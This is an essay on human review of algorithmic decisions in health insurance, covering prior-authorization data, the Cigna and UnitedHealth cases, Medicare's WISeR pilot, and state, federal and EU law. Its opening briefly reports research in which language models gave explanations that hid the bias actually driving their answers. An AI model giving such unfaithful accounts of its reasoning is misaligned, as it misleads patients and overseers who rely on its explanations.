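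A patient can ask an LLM to explain its answer in plain language, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested this by giving models sample questions in which the correct option always came first. The models then became more likely to pick the first option on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, and doctors also sometimes make up their reasons after deciding.

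A simpler check, which doesn't require trusting the explanation, is for the patient or her doctor to change one fact, such as whether she lives alone, and see whether the recommendation changes. With an LLM this takes seconds, though they should run it more than once, since the answer can vary even when the facts stay the same.

### The belief that AI ignores what is unique

Many people assume that AI can't treat them as individuals. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered university students a free stress assessment. 40% signed up when they thought a doctor would make the diagnosis, but just over a quarter did when they thought a computer would, although the researchers described both as equally accurate. Across several experiments, the best explanation was what the researchers call uniqueness neglect, the worry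 that a machine will overlook what is special about one's case. People who thought of themselves as more unusual were more reluctant to use AI.

This is evidence about what people believe, and doesn't show that AI neglects what is unique about patients. The participants had not seen an AI do this. Their reluctance also disappeared when they were choosing for somebody else, even though such neglect would be just as bad for other people.

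The belief still matters because a patient who thinks the software will ignore what she says may tell it less, leaving it with less information about her. Longoni's team found that people accepted AI more readily when they heard that it would tailor its advice to them, or that a human would make the decision with its support. A clinic could honestly offer either assurance, but a company could also promise tailored advice and then provide advice meant for the average patient.

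### Who should judge what

The best reason to have a human judge the individual case is that the AI may be missing a fact, provided that person can question and examine the patient and has time to do so. This reason will weaken if AI gets better at finding out such facts from real patients. Someone who reviews one case at a time can't easily notice that an entire group is losing out, so the remedy for unrepresentative data is better data, a sensible choice of what to predict, and separate results for each group of patients. The patient should make the choice between a longer life and a more independent one.

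Insurers' decisions don't fit this division well, because the reviewer works from a file and applies a contract. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home, but a prediction that is right on average could be too short for a woman who lives alone up two flights of stairs. The patient and the people who care for her are the most likely to know about the stairs, so a human reviewer would be most useful if he asked them before refusing to pay.

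## Does human review of claims prevent wrongful denials?

Most prior authorization requests end in approval (about 92% in Medicare Advantage in 2024), so for most patients a human reviewer only adds a delay. If software approved the clear cases immediately, those patients would get their care sooner, and the insurer's doctors and nurses would have more time for the other cases.

The best figures on speed cover electronic requests in general, whether or not AI was involved. *Evaluation of the Fast Prior Authorization Technology Highway Demonstration* (2021), a study by the research institute RTI International that the insurers' association AHIP commissioned, found that the median wait for a decision fell from 18.7 hours to 5.7 when practices sent requests electronically. Physicians complete about 40 requests a week each, according to an American Medical Association survey cited by The Hertel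 Report. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, expects its rule on electronic prior authorization to save about $15 billion over ten years.

How much AI adds is less clear. According to California Insider, a spokesman for CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, said it approves more than 95% of "eligible" requests within 24 hours, but the company decides which requests are eligible. Mello, Trotsyuk and two Stanford colleagues reviewed the field in *Health Affairs* in January 2026. Their paper, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, says in its summary that concrete evidence on how well these tools work is scarce.

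In AHIP's *Health Plans Take Action to Simplify Prior Authorization* (2025), insurers pledged that in 2027 they would issue at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time when the request included all the necessary records. The pledge counts only approvals, so an insurer that received 1,000 complete electronic requests and approved 900 could meet it by approving 720 in real time. It could take as long as it does now over the other 280, including every denial. The insurers also affirmed that medical professionals would continue to review every request refused on clinical grounds.

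### Why approvals are easier to automate

Suppose the insurer of the 67-year-old with the tight chest covers a CT scan of the heart on three conditions. She must have symptoms, must have had an exercise test or be unable to take one, and must not have had the same scan in the past year. If her record is complete, checking it against this list takes no medical judgment. Software can do it in seconds, apply the list the same way every time, and show which passages in her record it relied on.

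If the software finds no exercise test, the patient may never have had one and should have. But the clinic may also have forgotten to attach the result, or a note about her bad knee may be on page 31 in words the software didn't recognise. The software has good evidence for approving a claim when it finds everything, but only weak evidence for denying one when something is missing. A wrong approval costs the insurer the price of a scan, while a wrong denial may leave a patient's heart disease untreated.

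Mello and her colleagues accept this reasoning and favour automating approval of clearly allowable requests. They also think clinics could use AI to attach the missing result before sending the request.

### How software can shape a denial that a person signs

UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, said in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners calls such statements technically true but says that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Sutter isn't neutral, because Ensemble handles billing for hospitals, which want insurers to pay, but insurers' own descriptions of their systems are consistent with hers.

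If 950 of 1,000 requests meet the insurer's criteria, a reviewer who sees all of them has grounds to refuse one in 20. If software first approves 850 of the good requests, she sees only the 50 bad ones and 100 good ones with incomplete files. A third of the requests she sees then deserve refusal, and the software has flagged every one as doubtful.

If the reviewer signs a denial for every claim the software couldn't approve, she issues 100 wrongful denials. If she calls the clinic about each gap, she may issue almost none. In both cases, the insurer can truthfully say that a person made every denial. Requiring a human reviewer therefore does very little by itself to prevent wrongful denials. The number depends almost entirely on how much time she has and what her employer rewards.

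Sutter adds that reviewers used to see random samples of ordinary requests and now see mainly the doubtful ones. That could change what they consider normal. Mello and colleagues worry more that when AI assembles the evidence and writes the summary, the reviewer may start with an idea of the "right" answer, which makes automation bias more likely. A summary that reads "no exercise test on file" is accurate, but it gives the reviewer no reason to turn to page 31.

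An insurer could measure this influence by giving two groups of reviewers the same requests, showing only one group the software's flag and summary, and comparing how often each group refuses. I know of no insurer that has published such a test. In Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, Mello says that insurers complain of being vilified but "haven't shared the information that would validate their claims".

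### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of empty review involved fairly simple software. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of the news organisation ProPublica, described a Cigna system called PxDx. It checked whether the diagnosis on a bill was one for which Cigna would pay for the procedure. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial.

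According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said they submitted denials in batches of 50.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that it applies after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. The last point is fair, but a patient may still be left with the bill.

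We can't tell from the 1.2-second reviews how many of the denials were wrong. If Cigna's list of diagnoses was sound, most of the denials may have been correct under the contract. But doctors working at that speed were unlikely to catch any errors the software made. Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed, without ruling on whether the patients were right.

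### nH Predict and the 90% figure

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that it used estimates from a tool called nH Predict to stop paying for care too early, against the advice of the patients' own doctors. The tool, made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares someone leaving hospital with records of earlier patients and estimates how many days of care they will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The families allege that it has an error rate of 90%.

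UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for planning care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the lawsuit's claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The judge did not rule on the tool's accuracy.

The plaintiffs say that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. By those figures, patients appealed about 20 of every 10,000 denials and won about 18. The reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

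An appeal also tests the insurer's decision to stop paying, which can be wrong even when the tool's prediction is right. Suppose the tool correctly predicts that half of a group of similar patients will be ready to go home by day 17. If the insurer stops paying for all of them that day, it cuts off the half who need longer too soon. A human reviewer ought to be most useful here, because she can find out whether a particular patient is ready.

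*UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023), by Casey Ross and Bob Herman for the medical news site STAT, suggests that staff had little freedom to do so. It describes a target for employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, or about four hours on a 17-day stay. If managers applied the target this strictly, an employee who learned about the two flights of stairs at home had a strong reason to ignore them.

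In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled, from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as the company automated more of the process. The staff accused insurers of replacing judgement about medical necessity with "a calculation about financial gain", as quoted in Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*. However, 2020 was an unusual baseline because insurers could suspend prior authorization during the pandemic. The denial rates also don't show how many of the extra denials were wrongful, or whether software caused them.

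### What successful appeals can show

In Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials in full or in part, according to KFF. Insurers therefore reversed about 9 of every 100 denials on appeal. The 80.7% rate can't be applied to all denials, because those that nobody appealed may have been wrong more or less often.

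If a is the share of denials that patients appeal and r is the share of appeals they win, and we treat every reversed denial as wrongful and every upheld one as correct, then the wrongful share of all denials lies between

a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

For 2024 that gives a range from 9% to 98%. To narrow it, we would have to know why people don't appeal. Some know their cases are weak, while others are too ill, can't understand the insurer's letter, or pay for the treatment themselves. Only the first reason suggests that the denials nobody appealed were mostly correct.

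Differences in appeal rates make it hard to compare how often insurers wrongly deny care. Patients appealed 1.6% of Kaiser's denials and won 51% of those appeals. They appealed 19.9% of CVS Health's denials and won more than 90%. Kaiser therefore reversed fewer than 1 in 100 of its denials, and CVS about 18 in 100. Most of that gap comes from how often people appealed, so it would be rash to infer that CVS wrongly denies care at least 18 times as often as Kaiser. Kaiser also runs most of its own hospitals, so its doctors and reviewers may settle many disagreements before a denial.

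KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the first request lacked a document. Such a denial was still wrongful if the patient's condition entitled her to the care. But the reviewer may have judged the file correctly, and could have prevented the denial only by asking for the missing document.

Having independent experts review the files for a random sample of denials avoids the selection problem. The inspector general of the US health department did this with 250 prior authorization denials issued by the largest Medicare Advantage insurers during one week of June 2019. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care* (2022) found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is near the bottom of the range above and far below 80%, although it comes from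 an earlier year. If the same share held for the 4.1 million denials of 2024, more than 500,000 would have been wrongful.

### Wrongful denials without AI

The inspector general's sample is also the best evidence of how human reviewers perform without modern AI. The denials date from before insurers had LLMs, though some insurers already used simpler algorithms. Many of the wrongful denials happened because insurers applied criteria that Medicare doesn't have, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI. A conscientious reviewer who followed the company's rules would have denied those requests too.

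In a separate sample of unpaid bills, insurers should have paid 18% of those they denied. The inspector general traced most of these wrongful denials to people overlooking documents during manual review and to errors in insurers' computer systems. Software that reliably found the overlooked documents would have prevented some of these denials.

Reversal rates were also high before the present wave of AI. Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* mentions a 2018 inspector general's report, which found that insurers reversed 75% of the denials that patients appealed from 2014 to 2016. KFF found a rate above 80% in every year from 2019 to 2024, while insurers' use of AI was growing. Because the rate was nearly as high a decade ago, a high rate alone doesn't show that AI is at fault, though the average could hide a change in which patients insurers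 refuse.

Human reviewers at traditional Medicare's contractors refused 22.9% of requests for approval in 2024, about three times the rate in Medicare Advantage. But patients won only 28.7% of appeals in 2022, the last year with comparable data. Traditional Medicare required approval for only a few services with a history of overuse, so more of the refusals may have been justified.

### Medicare's pilot in six states

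In January 2026, CMS began a trial of AI in traditional Medicare called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The trial runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and covers 13 kinds of service that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS had reason for concern, as Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

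Six technology companies handle the requests, and a clinician must review every denial. CMS pays the companies a share of the savings, up to 20% according to a lawsuit that Mondaq describes. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against insurers, gives the share as up to 25%. The article also reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

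CMS has not published full results. Most of what outsiders know comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that officials in Texas estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try, and that Cohere Health, the company there, said its technology is "never used to deny care".

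CMS chose these services for being overused, so their approval rates shouldn't be compared with the 92% in Medicare Advantage. Traditional Medicare's earlier programmes, which approved about 77%, are a better benchmark, though they covered different services. By that standard, 62% is low, and Virtix's rate is very low. Approval rates don't show whether these companies were wrongly refusing a lot of care or doctors in those states had been ordering a lot that Medicare shouldn't pay for.

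Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, in Newsweek, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. A clinician was supposed to have reviewed each of those denials. The letters contain questions, not findings, but they suggest that CMS didn't consider the clinicians' review enough.

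Appeals will be even less informative here than in Medicare Advantage. After a refusal, a doctor can appeal only by providing the treatment anyway and then submitting the bill, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Few clinics will want to give a costly treatment that Medicare has already declined to cover. This weakens one of the programme's main safeguards, because a company loses its payment for a case when the patient wins on appeal, but not when the patient gives up. A company might even gain from a patient who gives up, since the Government Accountability Office reports that the companies' pay depends on requests that "did not result in a paid claim".

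Patients can also lose care without a denial. CBS News describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had been getting a spinal injection every three months for years. Under WISeR he spent ten hours on the road to get one. His clinic then asked him to come back just to fill in a form about how he felt, and he didn't go.

The pilot didn't produce fast decisions either, at least at first. CMS told the companies to answer within 72 hours, but they often missed that limit, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. One company, Innovaccer, warned CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was. That was expensive for Medicare if the requests were wasteful, but it was safer for patients than delays or wrongful denials.

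The first study of the programme's effects, published in *JAMA* in October 2026 by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, compared the six states with the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other listed services by 19.5%. Procedures that CMS had considered for the list but left off showed no real fall, which is good evidence that the approval requirement caused the drop. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports that the drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second, possibly because some of the early drop was injections delayed by a backlog.

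In the commentary *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, the physician Levin-Scherz (2026) takes the more favourable view that the listed services are mostly of little value, though some patients might benefit from them. Neprash said the key question is whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, which "we can't yet answer". The study also can't isolate the AI's effect, because any new requirement to ask permission would probably have reduced use.

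Senate Democrats tried to end WISeR over the summer but lost on a party-line vote. CMS still plans to expand it, according to internal documents described in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

### Making the review count

Mello and her colleagues call the current form of human review a "toothless human-in-the-loop". They found that staff who handle claims often lack clinical expertise, work under extreme time pressure and may struggle to notice AI errors. They also warn about training AI on insurers' past decisions. If an insurer wrongly refused to cover a treatment for years, the software may learn to do the same, and a reviewer who compares the new refusal with past decisions will find that they match.

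Their main remedy is to limit AI to straightforward approvals. For more complex requests, insurers would have to attest that a medical professional assessed each one without an AI-generated summary or denial recommendation. The professional would read the file itself, "even if less time is saved". They also want insurers to apply the strictest checks to tools that could wrongly mark a request as not approvable, train the staff who use AI, test for bias, and disclose which tools they used and the results.

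This would deal with the slanted summary but not the routing. A reviewer who knows that software approves the easy cases can tell, without reading any recommendation, that it did not approve the one she has been given. Insurers could fix that by mixing in a random sample of requests that the software would have approved. An attestation is also easy to sign, and Cigna's doctors signed too. A reviewer with forty faxed pages, no summary and three minutes may do worse than one with a good summary, so the rule would also need to give reviewers enough time to read.

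Mello and colleagues also want AI to help patients appeal, which could change the insurer's incentives. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $1,000 scan. If patients appeal wrongful denials as often as other denials, the insurer keeps about $907 on average, before the cost of handling appeals. If AI made appeals so easy that patients appealed half of all denials and won as often as they do now, the insurer would keep about $597. Patients would probably win less often, because they would appeal weaker cases and insurers could use AI to contest the appeals.

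Even if appeals improved, patients would still have to wait. Regulators could find out whether reviewers prevent wrongful denials in the first place by repeating the inspector general's study each year with a random sample of denials from every insurer. For each denial, they could record what the software recommended and how long the reviewer had the file open.

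## What the law requires of the human reviewer in coverage decisions

Under most American rules on AI in coverage decisions, software may approve a request, but only a qualified person may refuse it as not medically necessary. The rules differ in what that person must do before refusing.

### California, Arizona and Medicare Advantage

Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may determine medical necessity. That person must review and consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. An older part of the statute already reserved denials for licensed professionals, so the main additions are the explicit limit on AI and the list of what the reviewer must consider.

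Software can probably still approve requests, because the sentence about who determines medical necessity refers back to the older part of the law, which covers only denials and modifications. Read alone, that sentence would stop software from approving anything. The ban on delay is also unclear. If software approves 850 requests immediately and sends another 150 to a queue where they wait four days, it has arguably delayed care for 150 patients. An insurer would presumably answer that its staff caused the wait.

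California also regulates the software. For instance, the software may not base its output solely on data about groups, and insurers must let regulators inspect it. It must not "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee", a condition that, read literally, no software that ever makes a mistake could meet.

Arizona's law, which is much shorter, took effect at the start of July 2026. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), an insurer's medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment, and "not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2175*, a medical director already had to sign each refusal of prior authorization and take responsibility for it. The new law also requires the director to examine the case.

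The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents the law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker, but the enacted text never mentions AI. An earlier version, as summarized by the Arizona House of Representatives, had two provisions that the enacted law lacks: a ban on using AI to deny care on medical grounds, and a clause that made it unprofessional conduct to deny a claim without individual review.

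Arizona's law doesn't mention AI, so an insurer there couldn't avoid it by arguing that its software isn't AI, as Cigna says of its PxDx system. The law bars medical directors from relying "solely" on recommendations from "any other source", which covers a simple program as well as an LLM or a nurse. But the word "solely" weakens the rule. A medical director who accepts the software's recommendation after glancing at one page of the chart has not relied on the software alone. She may not have exercised independent judgement either, but that would be hard to prove.

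Federal regulations require Medicare Advantage plans to base each decision on Medicare's coverage criteria and on the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes (eCFR, *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*). If a plan expects to deny coverage, a licensed physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must review the decision before the plan issues it, under a related rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*.

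In February 2024, according to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, CMS said that algorithms may assist in coverage decisions, but that an algorithm that decides from a larger data set instead of the patient's own record "would not be compliant". A plan would break this rule if it ended every nursing home stay on the day a tool predicted, however accurate the tool was on average.

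The federal rule also limits the criteria reviewers apply. Plans may not deny basic benefits under criteria that Medicare doesn't recognise. They may write their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and must publish those they write with the supporting evidence. This could prevent many wrongful denials like those the inspector general found in the 2019 sample.

### Other states, and a bill that failed

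*AI health insurance laws* (2026), by the industry group RISE, lists seven states that passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. More than a dozen states now have such a law. The new laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are already in force, and the others take effect in 2027 or 2028. The Illinois law concerns downcoding, in which an insurer pays a bill as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service.

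National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) compares four state laws. Washington's reviewers must consider the same three things as California's, and Utah's requirement of independent judgement is worded almost the same as Arizona's. In Iowa, software may do the first review but can't be the only basis for a denial. Georgia requires a "clinical peer" to take part, and the software may not supersede that person's judgement.

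Some states also require insurers to report their use of AI. Washington's insurers must report what percentage of their prior authorization denials AI "aided". Maryland's must tell the state every quarter whether they used AI in adverse decisions, according to the AMA. RISE adds that Maryland's insurance commissioner may investigate a significant rise in denials.

Florida came close to passing a stricter law. The Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), a staff analysis, describes the bill as it stood in late February. That version would have required a reviewer to analyse each claim independently of any AI, check the accuracy of the AI's output, and only then decide whether to refuse the claim. The insurer would have had to record who decided, when, and on what basis. The House passed the bill 108 to 0 on March 5, but it died in the Senate's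 rules committee eight days later, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026).

Doctors' associations have been the main supporters of these laws. According to the California Senate, Tanya Spirtos, president of the California Medical Association when SB 1120 passed, said that AI should never replace "the expertise and compassion of a trained physician". Expertise is the stronger reason, since an insurer's physician has little chance to show a patient compassion.

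Insurers complain mostly about the burden of complying with different laws. *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (Tahir and Sausser, 2026) quotes Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, a trade group for non-profit insurers, who says that dealing with a patchwork of state and federal laws takes time away from getting patients the right care. The insurers' association AHIP wants one national approach. A company that operates in ten states may have to produce ten different reports. But Cigna's chief executive told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial", and if that is true of insurers generally, a rule against AI denials should add very little to their burden.

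### Why the law treats approvals and denials differently

A wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment she needs, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money. The insurer therefore has good reason to look for wrongful approvals even if no law requires it. It has much less reason to look for wrongful denials, and few patients appeal.

One objection is that unnecessary treatment also harms people. The Medicare Advantage rule (CMS, 2023) lists protecting patients from unnecessary care as one of the purposes of prior authorization. An unneeded scan may expose a patient to radiation, and an unneeded spinal operation can leave them worse off. A patient whose operation is approved is also unlikely to ask anyone to check whether the approval was a mistake.

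How much human review of approvals matters depends on the treatment. Suppose 2 in every 100 approvals by software are wrong, a human reviewer would catch one of the two, and each review costs $25. If the requests are for $1,000 scans, reviewing 100 approvals costs $2,500 and saves $1,000. If they are for $50,000 operations, the same reviews save $50,000 and spare one patient an unnecessary operation. So there is a good case for having humans review some approvals, but California's and Arizona's laws don't distinguish between a scan and an operation.

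The other objection is that insurers recover their costs through premiums. When a refusal requires a clinician's time and an approval doesn't, insurers have a reason to approve cheap but doubtful requests, and everyone who pays premiums shares the cost. The size of that cost is unclear. Arizona's legislative budget staff said they couldn't estimate the effect of House Bill 2175 in advance, and Florida's House staff called the cost to insurers "indeterminate".

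### What the wording secures

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Tahir and Sausser that most of the state bills he has seen require a person to sign off on AI's decisions without specifying what that means. He also said that automation bias tends to set in over time. His complaint is generally fair, but some bills require more than others.

| Rule | What the reviewer must consider | Limit on relying on software | Who may refuse |
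|---|---|---|---|
| California | The doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her circumstances | Software may not deny, delay or modify care | A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues |
| Arizona | Not listed | Independent judgement, with no sole reliance on any other source | The insurer's medical director |
| Medicare Advantage | The patient's history, physician recommendations and clinical notes | Software may assist but may not replace the individual record | A licensed health professional with suitable expertise |
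| Washington | The same three things as California | AI may not be the only basis | A licensed health professional acting within their scope of practice |
| Florida (failed) | The claim, and the accuracy of any AI output | Analysis independent of AI | Anyone with legal authority to adjust or deny claims |

None of these laws sets a minimum review time. Spending ten minutes on each of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 would have taken about 683,000 hours, or the work of roughly 340 full-time reviewers. That is few for plans that cover more than 30 million people, so cost is a poor excuse for very short reviews. A fixed minimum might still achieve little, because a reviewer could leave the file open without reading it.

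Most of the texts require the reviewer to consider the patient's history, which implies access to the record, but they don't settle whether reading the software's summary is enough. If our 67-year-old's bad knee is recorded on page 31 and the summary omits it, a reviewer who read only the summary could claim in good faith to have considered her history. Florida's requirement of independent analysis would have made that claim harder to defend.

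Florida's bill had the weakest qualification requirement of the five, because a person with authority to deny claims need not be a clinician. California requires the reviewer to be competent in the clinical issues, but does not require a cardiologist to decide on a heart scan. In Washington, the insurer must tell the patient and her doctor the reviewer's credentials, board certifications and specialty after a denial, so they can check whether the reviewer specializes in the relevant field.

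A regulator could learn a lot from simple records about whether reviewers are really reviewing claims. Florida's bill would have required a record of the date and time of each decision. If a reviewer signed 400 denials in an hour, those records would show an average of at most nine seconds on each. California's insurers must give the requesting doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. A doctor treating a patient's bad knee, for example, could call and ask how the reviewer assessed it. California's regulators can also fine an insurer for each failure to meet the statute's requirements.

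Washington's percentage will be harder to interpret. If software approves the easy requests and passes the rest to a human reviewer without a recommendation, an insurer might report that AI aided none of its denials.

Michael Dunn, a family physician on the board of the Arizona Medical Association, told Arizona PBS's *New AI and insurance claims* (2025) that he can tell when AI was involved in a denial because the reasons are usually "silly". But insurers were already refusing MRI scans because patients had not had an X-ray before LLMs were in use, so a silly reason is weak evidence of AI. A regulator would do better to check the reason for a denial, whether written by a person or by AI, against the patient's record.

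### Plans that state law cannot reach

Many Americans with private insurance get no protection from these state laws. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on employers' benefit plans, overrides state laws that "relate to" such plans. States may still regulate an insurance company that sells a policy to an employer. But many large employers self-insure, which means they pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, and states can't regulate those plans as insurance. About two-thirds of covered workers are in self-insured plans, according to KFF's surveys of employers. Two patients whose plans are run by the same insurer could therefore have different rights, depending on whether their employers self-insure.

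Jennifer Oliva proposes a way around this in *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA*, due out in the *Michigan Law Review* in 2027. As Monahan (2026) explains in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, states would regulate the software as a product, much as the FDA regulates high-risk medical devices. A vendor would have to validate its algorithm before selling it, monitor it afterwards, and disclose enough for patients to appeal. Oliva argues that, because these duties would fall on vendors rather than health plans, courts should treat the law like any general product safety law, which ERISA doesn't override.

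Oliva admits that courts might disagree, but argues that even then the law would cover other kinds of plan, including Medicaid and Medicare Advantage plans. Her claim about Medicare Advantage seems optimistic, because that program has its own pre-emption clause, under which federal standards displace most state rules other than those on licensing and solvency. Vendor and plan can also be hard to separate, as they are with nH Predict and UnitedHealth. And validating software doesn't control how an insurer's managers use it.

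Federal regulations under ERISA require a plan to consult a suitably trained health professional when it decides an appeal that depends on medical judgement, and to decide without deferring to the original denial. Monahan's phrase for the present rules on algorithms in self-insured plans, a "regime of nothing", is therefore a little too strong. But the requirements help only people who appeal, because the regulations have no equivalent for the first decision.

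The federal government may also try to remove the state laws that do apply. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order seeking to pre-empt most state regulation of AI. Under the order, the administration would sue states whose rules it considers excessive and withhold some of their federal funding. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told Tahir and Sausser that a challenge to the order would be very likely to succeed, because the power to override state law generally belongs to Congress. By then, Congress had twice considered and declined to pass a ban on state AI laws. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that Congress was considering AI legislation again in May 2026. Seven states passed their laws after the order came out.

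If Congress overrode state laws on AI, Arizona's law might survive because it never mentions AI, so a court could treat it as an ordinary rule about how medical directors do their jobs. California would probably lose the part of its statute that regulates software but keep the older part that reserves denials for licensed professionals.

### Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply in some cases, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but the person can then usually demand that a human intervene. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data.

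Guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018 give "solely" more force here than it has in Arizona. Under them, human involvement counts only if the person considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a flag that an insurer's reviewers almost always follow might count as the decision, even though a person signs the letter. No American text above goes that far. However, the SCHUFA case concerned credit, so a court would have to extend it to insurance.

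Section 37 of Germany's data protection act lets an insurer approve a customer's request automatically, even using health data. The insurer can also automate decisions that apply binding rules on medical fees, but if it pays less than the customer asked for, the customer can demand a human review.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the quality of review. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them. According to a July 2026 National Law Review article, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will now apply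 from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act may not cover a private insurer's claims software. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that sets prices or assesses risk for health insurance, but doesn't mention claims. Article 14 is more likely to cover public health insurers, because the list also includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care.

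## Does a human signature make someone answerable?

Suppose software reads the 67-year-old's heart scan as normal, her doctor signs the report, and she has a heart attack two months later. Her family wants someone to be accountable, but "accountable" could mean four things.

People who ask who is answerable for a mistake may want to know what caused it. Investigators could trace the mistake to the software, the data its developer used, the hospital that bought the software and the doctor who signed. They could trace the causes just as well if no doctor had signed.

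When a patient is harmed, people may want somebody to blame. A person deserves blame only if they could and should have acted differently, but they need not have decided the patient's case. A manager who bought the AI software without testing it on the hospital's patients might deserve more blame than anyone who saw the patient's scan.

They may want money for her care. That takes a payer with enough money and a rule about when it pays. Hospitals already pay for their employees' mistakes and could pay for their software's mistakes too.

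Or they may want reasons. A hospital can explain how the software works and how often it is wrong, whoever made the decision. But if it owes the family an explanation from someone who weighed her case and stands by the decision, a person must have weighed it. Parsons and Rodman care most about this kind of accountability, the only one of the four that strictly requires a human to have decided the case.

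### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. Normally, the operator of a machine answers for the result if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. Both rules depend on control, since the manual tells the operator what the machine will do. If a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, neither can predict what it will do, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either.

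One of his examples is software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but took less care to avoid false alarms. If the software tells a healthy man that he has cancer, nobody seems to be at fault. The designers made the safer choice, and there was no pathologist to correct the result.

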